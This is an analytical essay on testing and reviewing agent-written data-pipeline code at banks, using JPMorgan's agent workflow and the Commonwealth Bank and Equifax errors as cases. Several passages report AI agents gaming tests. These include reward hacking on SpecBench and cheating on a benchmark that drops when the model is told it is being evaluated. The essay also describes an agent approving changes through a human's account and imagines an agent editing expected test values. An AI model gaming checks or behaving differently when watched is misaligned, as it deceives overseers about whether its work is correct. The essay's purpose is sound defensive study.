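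Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. If one program fails 4 of 20 tests and another fails 5, chance would give 4 × 5 ÷ 20 = 1 shared failure on average. In 65.9% of pairs, the programs shared significantly more failures than chance predicts. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, the figure rose to 71.8%. Most of the models were small or old by late-2026 standards, but the repeat of the 1986 experiment included some programs from newer models, and its programs also failed together.

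The choice of model mattered most, and changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference. A majority vote among five programs from the same model achieved only 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 44% for a mix of models.

Both recent studies compared programs with other programs. Their findings probably carry over to tests, because writing a test also requires working out the right answer from the same request, if only for a few inputs. The gap between 14% and 25% that Konstantinou and colleagues measured is more direct evidence, and it shows that seeing the faulty code makes the problem worse.

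At JPMorgan, all the agents ran on the same model. The prompt describes the test case generator as an experienced designer of unit tests and the code generator as a PySpark specialist, but these roles probably do little to make the tests independent of the code. A bank would likely gain more by having a different model write the tests from the request before it sees the script.

A different model would still work from the same documents. If the description of the customer table doesn't mention that the table has a row for each address, the coder and the tester may both assume one row per customer. A single query can count the rows and the distinct customer numbers in the real table. If the two counts differ, the tester should list A twice.

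## Pass-rate thresholds and what they let through

A test with a two-address customer protects the bank only if failing it can block the code. In JPMorgan's workflow it might not, because the test case coder succeeds when more than 80% of the tests pass. A suite has at most ten tests, and one with six to ten can succeed despite a single failure, which could be the two-address test. Thakur and colleagues give no reason for choosing 80%.

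### How many failures the rule allows

Under this rule, fewer than a fifth of the tests may fail. One failure in five is exactly a fifth, so a suite of up to five tests can have no failures, and a suite of six to ten can have one.

| Tests in the suite | Pass rate with one failure | Pass rate with two failures | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 50% | 0 |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 0 |
| 6 | 83% | 67% | 1 |
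| 8 | 88% | 75% | 1 |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 1 |

The exact wording matters because a rule of "at least 80%" would allow one failure in a suite of five tests and two in a suite of ten.

The way an agent divides its tests also changes the result. Suppose the spending job has five tests, and the one with two addresses fails because the job writes 200. The pass rate is 80%, so the job doesn't get through. If the agent then splits a passing test for refunds and missing amounts into one test for each, five of the six tests pass. The rate rises to 83% and the same job gets through, although the tests still check the same things.

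If only one test in a suite of ten exercises a fault, the fault always gets through when the other nine pass. This could easily happen with the duplicated customer, because a limit of ten tests leaves little room for a second test of the same case. With a second test, the fault would cause two failures in ten, which is enough to stop the job.

A pass rate counts every test equally, however serious the fault, so a test that a column name is in lower case counts as much as a test that spending isn't doubled. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) raises a similar problem with AI benchmarks, which often don't measure how prone a model is to catastrophic errors. Its example is that deleting a production database is far worse than misspelling a command.

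### The case for tolerating a failure

The main argument for a threshold below 100% is that generated tests are often wrong themselves. Suppose each of ten tests has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and that a wrong test fails on correct code. The probability that correct code passes all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

A bank that insisted on ten passes would therefore turn away about two correct scripts in three. If it allows one failure, the probability rises to

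0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.74.

Under the same assumption, correct code passes a suite of five tests 59% of the time and a suite of six 89% of the time, because the 80% rule allows one failure in six tests but none in five. An agent with five tests can therefore improve its chances of passing by adding almost any sixth test.

In practice, wrong tests probably aren't independent, because a single misreading of the request can make several of them wrong. In the extreme case, the ten tests are either all right, which happens 90% of the time, or all wrong. Correct code then passes 90% of the time under either rule, so allowing one failure doesn't help it pass more often.

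Human-written tests can also be too strict. The SWE-bench family of benchmarks gives agents real problems from open-source projects and grades their patches (changes to existing code) with tests from the original fix. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to check whether those tests require details that the task description leaves open. The models flagged 23% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which human annotators had already screened for this kind of problem, and 35% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

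In one flagged task, a web form crashed when someone entered an enormous year. The test requires the form to return exactly "0-0-0" in that case, but the task description doesn't include this requirement. A reasonable patch that stops the crash and returns the values the user entered therefore fails the test.

These are percentages of tasks, most of which have their own tests, so they can't confirm the 10% in the calculation. But they make it hard to argue that every failing test is evidence against the code.

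### Judging failures one at a time

The bank can find out why a test failed, though, and then either correct the test or send the code back. A suite that meets JPMorgan's rule has at most one failing test, so this would usually take a reviewer a few minutes per pull request. The bank could then require every remaining test to pass, and it would no longer reject correct code because of the agent's bad tests.

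Averaging doesn't have this advantage, because a lower threshold admits both more correct code and more faulty code. For example, suppose the job that writes 200 faces one correct test that exposes the fault and nine others that are each wrong 10% of the time. On the first attempt, the job gets through 39% of the time, when the other nine tests all happen to pass. Once the agent has repaired those nine, the job gets through every time. The repairs weaken the gate against this fault because the wrong tests had been blocking the job by accident.

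Language models could do part of the judging. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, saw only the task description and the tests. They classified each thing a test required as stated in the description, implied by convention or existing code, or left open. Among tasks already known to be overly strict or sound, both judges flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and only 4% of the sound ones. GPT-6.1 Sol alone flagged 18% of the sound ones, while Claude alone did as well as the pair.

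The researchers then had Claude loosen the flagged tests and reran them on 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% passed. Some may have passed only because the new tests were too weak, since 29% of failed patches also passed when the researchers forced Claude to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. The judges were also slightly inconsistent, and repeating the same prompt changed the verdict on 6 of 138 tasks. A bank could reasonably use such judges to sort its failing tests, but a person should decide any case that affects an amount of money.

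Some tests are too important to average at all. A gate can make them mandatory in a few lines:

```python
required_ok = all(t.passed for t in tests if t.required)
pass_rate = sum(t.passed for t in tests) / len(tests)
accept = required_ok and pass_rate > 0.8
```

For the spending job, the mandatory tests would include the customer with two addresses and the check that the job neither creates nor loses money. Whoever requested the feature should help choose them, and the coding agent shouldn't be able to change the `required` label. The list has to be short, and someone has to work out the expected values by hand, because a wrong mandatory test blocks correct code every time.

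### How retries weaken a gate

A gate is easier to pass when the same work can try it repeatedly. If wrong code has a probability p of passing on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it passes at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.1, wrong code has a 41% chance of passing within five attempts. JPMorgan's agents may retry up to five times. If the first attempt doesn't count as a retry, they get six attempts, and the chance rises to 47%. The planner can also call the same agent again later. If that allows a new set of retries, wrong code would have a 72% chance of passing within twelve attempts.

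Retries also help correct code pass, so the share of accepted scripts that are wrong is a more useful measure for a bank. Suppose agents write 100 scripts, 80 of them correct. On each attempt, an agent writes a new set of tests for the same script. Correct scripts pass 74% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, and wrong ones pass 10% of the time.

| Attempts allowed | Correct scripts accepted | Wrong scripts accepted | Wrong share of accepted scripts |
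|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 2 | 3% |
| 5 | 80 | 8 | 9% |

The bank gets 27 more scripts, but the share that is wrong almost triples.

In JPMorgan's workflow, each attempt builds on the last. The test case coder rewrites only the failing tests, so passes can accumulate across attempts and a whole new suite never has to pass at once. This helps wrong code as much as correct code. When the code generator rewrites the script instead, the retry may remove the fault, as intended, but the agent may also fit the script to the particular tests it keeps failing.

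*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents' pass rates on visible and hidden tests. The agents built 30 programs, ranging from a parser for a common data format to an operating system kernel. They could run the visible tests, each covering one feature, as often as they liked. The hidden tests combined the features in ways the specification required. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap between the two pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points.

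More rounds of revision didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse. The researchers call the gap reward hacking, meaning the agent pursues the score over the real goal. That term seems too strong for the whole gap, since an agent may simply fail to make the parts of a large program work together. Either way, the visible pass rate overstated how well the program worked.

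A bank's feature scripts are much shorter than these programs. The largest gap for reference programs under 10,000 lines was 21 points, so banks should probably expect a smaller one. But the spending job still has this kind of fault, because its total is wrong only when the join and the sum run together. A test of the join can pass because the join correctly matches every purchase with every address, and a test of the sum can pass because the sum correctly adds the rows it receives.

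One remedy is to keep a few tests that the agents never see and run them once, at the end. If the agents receive the results and try again, the tests gradually stop being hidden. The pull request could also show how many attempts the agents needed to pass the suite, because a pass on the sixth attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

### At least one success, or success every time

A bank may also run the whole workflow several times on the same request. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then

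probability of at least one success in k runs = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

probability of success in all k runs = pᵏ.

An agent with an 80% chance of passing a task on each run has a 99% chance of passing at least once in three independent runs, but a 51% chance of passing all three times. The gap widens with more runs, so an agent can look nearly perfect or quite unreliable depending on which figure a report uses. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* notes that benchmarks usually ask many different questions and often don't report whether a model can do the same task correctly again.

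JPMorgan's success rate of 0.833 is an average over runs and tasks, so it doesn't show how often a task succeeds at least once in three runs or how often it succeeds in all three. If every task had the same 0.833 chance on every run, these figures would be 99.5% and 58%. If five tasks in six always succeeded and the sixth never did, both would be 83%. A bank could manage the second situation much more easily, because it could find out which tasks to keep away from the agent.

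Success in at least one of k runs is useful only if someone can tell which run succeeded, and this is often impossible for a new feature. Success in all k runs matters most when the agent will repeat the same kind of work with little supervision.

Extra runs can still expose errors. If two scripts give customer A a total of 100 and the third gives 200, someone should investigate. Agreement among the three is weaker evidence that the total is right, since programs from the same model tend to share mistakes.

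### Tests that fail at random

Engineers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail on the same code. The spending test in the previous section could become flaky because it reads its result with `first()`, which returns the first row of the output. With only customer A in the data, that row is always A's. If someone adds customer B, the test may compare B's total with the expected total for A, because Spark doesn't guarantee the order of the rows. Tests that depend on today's date or on a busy computer responding in time can also be flaky.

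If each of ten tests fails at random 2% of the time, correct code fails at least one of them in 18% of runs. Allowing one failure cuts the share of runs in which correct code is rejected to under 2%, which is another argument for the 80% rule. But the allowance applies equally to random and real failures. Rerunning the failed test on the same code often shows which kind it is, since a bug that doubles a total to 200 will do so every time. A retry is different because the agent changes something first.

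Many teams rerun a failed test and accept the code if it then passes. This is risky because the job itself may behave randomly. Suppose a job totals spending by region and, for a customer with two addresses, keeps whichever one Spark returns first. The customer's region can then change from day to day. If a correct test catches this half the time, the job has an 87.5% chance of passing at least one of three runs, but only a 12.5% chance of passing all three. It is safer to keep every result and treat a mix of passes and failures as a fault that someone has to explain.

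### Code that passes and is still wrong

Even a perfect pass rate can mean little if the tests don't cover what changed. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave three models one attempt at each of 212 past changes to eight open-source C projects. The changes were 187 bug fixes, with a median length of four lines, and 25 small new features. Each affected a single function. The researchers ran the projects' own test suites where they could, and two doctoral students independently inspected every patch.

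GPT-4o's patches passed 124 of the 143 test suites that ran, or 87%. The inspectors judged 69 of its 212 patches correct, or 33%. The two percentages cover different sets of patches, because one project had no test suite and some patches didn't compile. But the projects with suites had only 60 correct patches, so at least 64 of the 124 that passed were wrong.

The gap was widest in FFmpeg, a large program for processing audio and video. Test suites ran on 56 of GPT-4o's 75 patches, and all 56 passed. The inspectors judged 10 of the 75 patches correct, so at least 46 of the passing patches were wrong.

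Many of the original changes came without a new test, so the suites mostly checked that the patch hadn't broken anything else. In eight of the FFmpeg tasks, GPT-4o returned the code unchanged, and unchanged code will usually still pass its existing tests. Current models would make far fewer such mistakes than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but the weakness in the suites doesn't depend on the model. If a bank asks an agent to fix the doubled total, at least one test should fail on the old code and pass on the new code.

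SWE-bench's tests meet that condition, and they still accept faulty patches. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and some because they check too little. Changing the threshold can't correct both kinds of error. Reviewers chose insufficient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Aggarwal and Hu cite an earlier project, SWE-ABS, whose stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from 30 leading entries.

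Maintainers judge a patch on more than whether it passes the project's tests. In a comparison published in March 2026, four maintainers from three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches to SWE-bench Verified tasks without being told who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had merged.

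A refusal didn't always mean the code gave wrong results. Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or failed to solve the problem. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as a developer would, and the newest models in the comparison were from 2025. The benchmark is also increasingly contaminated, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), meaning that models may have seen its tasks in training. Contamination probably makes the gap look smaller, if anything, since a model that remembers the original fix should write code the maintainers like.

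Agents also sometimes pass tests without meeting the specification. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this with tests that contradict the specification, so any pass involves a violation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative measurement from November 2026, in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark designed to tempt models to cheat, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one task, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, so rates measured in tests may understate how often it cheats in ordinary work.

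## The delay between an error and its discovery

Code that passes its tests but is still wrong keeps writing wrong data until somebody notices. The detection delay is the time between an error and its discovery. Within an agent workflow, this delay is easier to count in steps. If an agent picks the wrong column in step 1 and a test fails as a result in step 6, the delay is five steps, which mostly wastes computing time. After release, the delay is measured in days, and each day the job writes another wrong table that other programs may use.

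### A wrong column in the JPMorgan workflow

Suppose the configuration file for the spending job wrongly names `amount_local`, the column that mixes yen and dollars. The file has the right format, so it passes its gate in step 1. The next three agents pick reusable functions, outline the script and describe the tests, but none of them runs the job. The script first runs in step 5 and finishes without an error because the column exists. Only the tests in step 6 can reveal the mistake, and only if one includes a foreign-currency purchase.

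Thakur and colleagues list their workflow's reliance on downstream validation as a limitation, noting that it "can delay error detection". Downstream validation means judging an early piece of work only by whether later steps that use it succeed. It is hard to avoid entirely, because an outline or a list of functions cannot be run until another agent turns it into code.

How much of the later work is wrong depends on where the mistake began. In the published prompts, only the code generator and the test case coder receive the configuration file. The outline and the test descriptions are based on the request and the dataset descriptions. If the config generator introduced the mistake, the outline and test descriptions may still be right, unless the planner's instructions repeat the wrong column. If the request itself specifies the wrong column, `amount_local`, they probably contain the same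 mistake, and the tests are unlikely to expose it.

Returning to the configuration after a failed test also takes time. A failure in step 6 can lead back to it only through the code generator, and the corrected file then has to go through the outline and the test descriptions again, so the run takes at least 12 steps, twice the minimum. The planner may ask a human developer for help at any step, and the developer can shorten the run by correcting the file directly. A rule that compares the column's currency with the requested one would save even more time by rejecting the file in step 1.

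### Tracing a fault to its source

The planner has to identify the configuration file as a possible source of the error before it can send the work back, and its prompt discourages this. The prompt lists the agents that have succeeded, with instructions not to call them again without a strong reason and to avoid repeated calls to any agent as far as possible. The config generator has been on the list since step 1. These instructions save time when the fault is in the latest work, which is probably the usual case, but they make an early fault harder to find.

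The code generator can also repair a fault in the wrong place. If the configuration file names `cust_no` instead of `customer_id`, the script crashes and the generator tries to fix it. Its prompt includes an instruction to rename columns where necessary, so it might add a line that renames `customer_id` to `cust_no`. The script then runs and the workflow records a success, but the configuration file is still wrong. The next program that reads the file may crash for the same reason, perhaps months later, when nobody remembers the renaming.

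For the same reason, failure counts can be misleading about which agent made the error. Thakur and colleagues attribute the early agents' many successes partly to this delay in checking. When a poor outline leads to a script that crashes, the outline is still counted as a success, and the failure is counted against the code generator. A bank that used these counts to choose which agent to improve could easily pick the wrong one. It would learn more by recording which file had to be changed to fix each failure. If a crash stops only after someone corrects the configuration, the failure should be counted against the config generator.

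### How often to check

After release, a bank can check a job's output at regular intervals. Let T be the interval between checks and q the probability that a check catches an error that is present. An error that begins at a random moment waits T/2 on average for the first check. Catching it takes 1/q checks on average, so a further 1/q − 1 intervals pass after the first check. Together this gives

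mean delay = T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2).

For a month of 30 days, the formula gives these delays:

| Chance of catching the error at each check | Monthly check | Weekly check | Daily check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 days | 3.5 days | 0.5 days |
| 50% | 45 days | 10.5 days | 1.5 days |
| 10% | 285 days | 66.5 days | 9.5 days |

If each check has a 50% chance of catching the error, the daily spending job writes an average of about 45 wrong tables before a monthly check finds it, or two if the check follows every run. If 1,000 customers with two addresses shop every day, the bank stores about 45,000 wrong totals with monthly checks and 2,000 with checks after every run.

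Frequent checking can make up for a weak check. A daily check that catches an error only one time in ten finds it sooner, on average, than a monthly check that never misses. But some errors last much longer than the average. If each check has a 50% chance of catching an error, one error in eight survives the first three checks. With monthly checks, that error goes undiscovered for more than two months, even if it began just before the first check.

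The formula assumes that every check has a fresh chance of catching the error. This is true if, for example, an employee picks customers at random each day and recalculates their totals from the purchases. If the job doubles the totals of 1% of customers, a sample of 69 has a

1 − 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 50%

chance of including at least one of them.

A fixed rule gives the same result each time it runs on the same error, so a schema check that accepts the doubled total today will accept it tomorrow. A bank may say that its daily check catches half of all errors when the check always catches one kind and never catches another. The formula doesn't apply to the second kind, and the delay lasts until someone finds the error in another way.

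### The cost of checking early

Early checks can't find every fault, because some appear only when individually correct parts are combined. The doubled total is one of these, so a bank still needs tests that run the whole job.

Early checks also take time and raise false alarms. If a daily check raises a false alarm on 2% of days, a single job will have about seven a year, but 500 jobs will have ten a day. Staff who have to investigate that many will probably start closing them without much thought.

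Kniazev, Kravchenko and colleagues (2025), in *app.build*, measured what happens when a team removes a layer of checks. Their system generated 30 small web applications from written requests, checking the work at each stage and sending errors back to the model for repair. People then judged whether each application was viable, meaning that it started and at least roughly matched the request, and scored its quality from 0 to 10. The researchers repeated the experiment with one kind of check switched off at a time:

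| Checks in use | Viable applications out of 30 | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22 | 8.06 |
| All except unit tests of the server code | 24 | 7.78 |
| All except the linter, which flags suspicious code without running it | 24 | 8.25 |
| All except browser tests, which click through the application | 27 | 8.62 |

Switching off the browser tests helped most. Kniazev and colleagues conclude that these tests rejected too many applications that worked. That seems plausible, but with 30 applications in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of five or more nearly one time in five.

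The unit test result is more relevant to a bank. Without unit tests, two more applications counted as viable, meaning that they started and looked right, but the share that passed the check on viewing and editing data fell from 90% to 60%. If the researchers had measured only viability, they would have concluded that the unit tests did harm.

They recommend keeping the unit tests of data operations and a light test that the application starts. They would limit the linter to rules about real errors and replace the full set of browser tests with a few tests of the most important paths. A bank could choose its early checks similarly, by looking at what each has rejected and how often the rejection was right.

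### Cheap checks first

The order of the checks affects their cost. *LLM4VV* (Sollenberger, Patel and colleagues, 2024) describes a process for screening test programs for compilers, which turn source code into something a computer can run. The process compiles each file, runs it, and then uses a language model to judge it. A file that fails one stage goes no further, so the model, which needs expensive graphics processors, judges only files that compile and run.

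Compiling files first can save a lot of work when many of them are bad. In *LLM4VV*, Sollenberger, Ali Zada and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier project in which ChatGPT-4 wrote such tests and only 54% of the Fortran ones compiled. Compiling first would remove nearly half of those Fortran files before the later stages. A compiler can also catch errors that a model misses. In the 2024 experiments, the model on its own did poorly at recognising basic syntax errors in one group of files, and a compiler finds those reliably.

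A bank's pipeline might have a schema check that takes one second and rejects 10% of scripts, unit tests that take a minute and reject 20%, and a full run that takes 30 minutes and also rejects 20%. If the rejections are independent, checking in this order takes about 23 minutes per script on average, compared with 31 minutes in the reverse order. The general rule is to divide each check's running time by its chance of rejecting a script, then run the checks from the lowest result to the highest. A quick check that rarely rejects anything may therefore belong later in the sequence.

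JPMorgan's workflow runs the whole script before the unit tests. This order is sensible because a script that crashes would fail most of the tests anyway, and those failures would add no new information. But if the full run is slow, running a few tests on tiny invented tables first could catch some faulty scripts within seconds.

When checks stop at the first failure, an agent doing the repairs has to fix each fault before it can detect the next. It makes more sense to run all the quick checks together, report every failure at once, and delay only the slow checks.

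### Commonwealth Bank's missing transaction code

The longest delays arise when a program keeps running normally and nobody compares its output with anything else, as happened at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. People made the error, but an AI agent could have made it just as easily. The bank and AUSTRAC, Australia's anti-money-laundering agency, later agreed on the facts in a statement attached to the bank's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018).

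Australian banks must report every cash transaction of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC within ten business days. In May 2012, Commonwealth Bank introduced machines that count cash deposits and credit them immediately. A program searched the bank's data for two transaction codes, 5022 and 4013, and reported any cash deposit under either code that reached the threshold. The process worked when the bank tested it at launch.

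Customers then began to see a wrong message in online banking about their deposits. To correct it, the bank gave some of the cash deposits a new code, 5000, in November 2012. Nobody added that code to the program that filed the reports, so the program kept reporting deposits with the old codes and left out those with the new one.

The bank came close to finding the error in 2013. That August, a compliance employee asked whether the bank was reporting all large deposits from the machines, according to the Federal Court of Australia in a later case about what the bank should have told investors. Colleagues picked out two deposits, of A$10,000 and A$10,500. In October an analyst found that both had code 5000 and that the bank had reported neither. The code was not on the program's list of cash transactions, so the analyst wrote that the reporting system was "performing as expected", but warned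 that if code 5000 should count as cash, "that's a bigger issue". The question went to the people responsible for the source system, and nothing further happened.

The analyst had verified the program without validating it. The program did what its specification required, but the specification lacked a code. The court thought further investigation would probably have revealed the general problem.

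AUSTRAC found the error 22 months later. On 7 August 2015, the bank sent the agency a report on a suspicious customer that mentioned two large cash deposits. AUSTRAC looked for the matching threshold reports, could not find them, and asked the bank about them on 11 August. By then the error had lasted 1,009 days. The agency took only four days to question the bank because it compared two sets of information that should have agreed.

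The bank had failed to file 53,506 reports on time, covering deposits of A$624.7 million. Of these reports, 1,656 were connected with money-laundering syndicates under police investigation, and a late report is much less useful to investigators because they can no longer trace the money. The A$700 million penalty in the Federal Court of Australia's *Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre* (2018) also covers other failures, such as not properly assessing the machines' risks, so it doesn't show what the missing code alone cost.

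Several checks could have found the error earlier:

| Check | Likely time of discovery |
|---|---|
| Repeat the launch test after adding the new code | Before release |
| Raise an alarm when a deposit has an unknown code | The first day |
| Match large cash deposits with reports every week | Within about a week |
| Watch the monthly number of all reports | Probably never |

The repeated launch test would have worked only if it included one of the deposits that now had code 5000. The alarm for unknown codes would need a complete list of the codes the machines use, including those for cheques, or it would go off constantly. Before making the change, somebody could also have searched the bank's programs for 5022 and 4013. An agent with access to every team's code could probably do this within minutes, but one with access only to its own team's code may repeat the original mistake.

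The weekly match is the most dependable of these because it doesn't require anyone to foresee the cause of an error. Commonwealth Bank introduced one in September 2017. Such a check has to identify cash independently of the reporting program, for example from the machine's count of the notes, because a check that used the same list of codes would miss the same deposits.

Matching the data is difficult. The court noted that the bank's systems filtered and reformatted it, so the first and last steps did not correspond one for one. Some deposits also settled a day later than others, so matching too soon would cause false alarms. In 2011 the consultants PwC had told the bank that it made no such comparisons in its transaction monitoring, a related process, and that they would not be simple. PwC also warned that without later reviews, failures might not be noticed immediately.

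Monitoring the total number of threshold reports would not have revealed the error, because too few were missing. On average, about 1,600 were missing each month, while the monthly total varied between 60,000 and 80,000 when the bank began to monitor it in 2018. Over the whole period, the missing reports were equal to only 2.3% of all the threshold reports the bank filed, but they made up about 95% of those due from the machines. A separate count for the machines would have been far more useful, though it would have been small at first, since the bank had only 58 of them in November 2012.

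### A blank field at the same bank

Commonwealth Bank made a second error in October 2012, while merging data from two systems. For some accounts, the merge left blank the field that shows whether an account is personal or commercial. Some rules for spotting suspicious transactions depended on that field and did not work as intended without it. The error affected 778,370 accounts. According to the Federal Court, 54,357 of them were affected for less than a month and 73,716 for more than two years.

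An employee noticed the blanks in June 2014 while developing new rules, after a delay of 20 months. A check for them needs only one line of PySpark:

```python
assert accounts.filter("account_type_desc IS NULL").count() == 0
```

The bank now checks the field for blanks every week. If it had done so in 2012, it would probably have found the error within days. The check is also easy to justify beforehand, because the bank only needs to know that the rules use the field.

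After discovering the error, the bank corrected the code in September 2014 but took until October 2015 to fill in the field for all the affected accounts, according to the statement it agreed with AUSTRAC. The court later stated that the bank corrected the last inactive accounts in September 2016.

### Equifax's fixed date

Equifax, a US company that keeps records of people's borrowing and sells credit scores to lenders, found a serious error much faster, but the error still did a lot of damage. According to the US regulator of consumer finance (CFPB, 2025), after a code change on 17 March 2022, the server that calculates scores used a fixed date instead of the current one in some calculations. For example, a model might include whether a customer had ever been 60 days late with a card payment, which the server would work out as of the wrong day.

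Equifax corrected the code on 8 April, after 22 days. By its own analysis, the scores of more than 600,000 people had been at least 10 points too low, and those of 139,000 had fallen by 25 points or more. Thousands may have received worse offers of credit. The delay was a small fraction of Commonwealth Bank's, but lenders used the scores straight away. A bank should therefore base the interval between checks on how quickly others act on the output.

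The regulator found that Equifax had introduced "test code" into its live system. The code used a fixed date, which is sensible in a test because the expected answer then stays the same from day to day. But a fixed date also makes the fault easy to miss, because the code gives the right answer if it is tested on that date.

Running the same customer record with two different current dates would have exposed the fault. If nothing else changes, moving the date forward by 60 days must add 60 days to the time since the last late payment. If the code uses a fixed date, the figure stays the same. Comparing the output of the old and new code before release would also have revealed the error. Equifax made a similar comparison afterwards to measure the damage.

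In the same month, another coding error at Equifax duplicated some disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. The company corrected the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. During the clean-up it found 10,000 more duplicates and traced duplicates to three of its systems. Some of the additional duplicates dated back to at least January 2020 and had gone unnoticed for about two years. Staff found them only because they were looking for duplicates from the newer error. A regular count of debts that appear twice in the same file would have caught both the old and the new duplicates.

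### Finding the wrong outputs afterwards

Once a bank discovers an error, it has to work out which outputs are wrong and who has used them. Commonwealth Bank could still file all 53,506 missing reports because its systems had kept records of the deposits and their codes. Nobody knows how many transactions went unmonitored on the accounts with a blank field.

Each day's spending table from an agent-written job should show which versions of the script and configuration file produced it. The bank should also keep the purchases and that day's customer table long enough to recalculate the totals. If somebody discovers the doubled total after 45 days, the bank can list the affected tables, correct them and tell the teams that used them. Without the old customer tables, it may not be able to tell which customers had two addresses on a given day.

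## Review, comparison runs and staged release

Stopping the spending job before its first live run is much easier than repairing its tables 45 days later. After the tests pass and the pull request is open, the bank can still review the change, compare its output with that of older code, and release it to a few users first.

### What a reviewer can see

A pull request shows a diff, the list of lines that a change adds, removes or alters. For the spending job, the diff includes the join, the sum, the configuration file and the tests. A careful reviewer can spot `amount_local` in a job that should total dollars, or a fixed date like the one behind Equifax's wrong scores. The diff also shows if an agent changed an expected total from 100 to 200 to make a test pass.

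The diff doesn't show the customer table, so the join looks the same whether or not that table lists anyone twice. The diff also doesn't show programs that the change affects but doesn't modify. At Commonwealth Bank, a reviewer of the change to deposit codes could have seen the new code 5000, but not the reporting program that searched only for the old codes.

Whoever opens the pull request can fill some of these gaps by attaching the original request, the number of rows and distinct customers in the real table, and a list of the programs that read the output. In *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), engineers at Bashi AI, a start-up that builds credit-analysis software, said their reviews of agents' work were useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values. Reviews added little when the engineers only read the diff or confirmed what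 automatic checks had already shown. These are a few people's opinions at one company, but they fit the spending job, where rereading the code would never reveal A's second address.

Attaching the original prompt may also help reviewers check or understand the code. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled parts of it as AI-generated and added an invented prompt. Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex pieces, though they didn't scan it more closely. Fourteen used the prompt, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. The researchers had planted faults but did not measure how many the participants found, so the extra time may not have made the reviews better.

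### Who reviews agents' code

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written changes to reasonably popular open-source projects on GitHub and found no recorded review for 61% of them. AI tools alone reviewed most of the rest, and a person took part in reviewing only about 16% of all the changes.

It would be easy to conclude that people neglect agents' code in particular. But in projects that had both kinds of pull request, people took part about equally often:

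| | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed by AI only | 41% | 35% |
| At least one human reviewer | 30% | 31% |

In these reviews, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% of those on pull requests written by people. Counting comments therefore overstates how much people evaluated the agents' code.

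Banks that require an approval for every change won't have these rates of missing review, but an approval doesn't prove that a person looked. From 3 October 2026, Bashi AI required approval from someone other than the author, and all 263 changes that Manji, the technical lead, examined in the following two weeks had one. For 71 of them, the only approval came from an agent using Manji's account. It was not possible to tell from the records whether Manji or the agent had made the decision, which would be a problem for any bank that must separate the roles of author and approver. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only people's approvals.

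An approval also covers only the version that the reviewer saw. In under three weeks at Bashi AI, later code changes cancelled 106 approvals, affecting a quarter of the pull requests. A bank should likewise accept test results and comparison runs only for the version that was run, because an agent that tidies the script afterwards may change its output.

### Models as reviewers

A bank could have a second model review every change at very little cost. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 agent-written patches to Django, a Python library for building websites. All 90 had passed their benchmark's tests, but stronger tests and a check of the labels identified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The reviewers could read the whole repository and run their own tests, but had no internet access.

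| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Even at the high effort setting, which makes the model do more work before it answers, the best reviewer accepted nearly half of the wrong patches. Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of these mistakes, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test may check for something the task description doesn't require.

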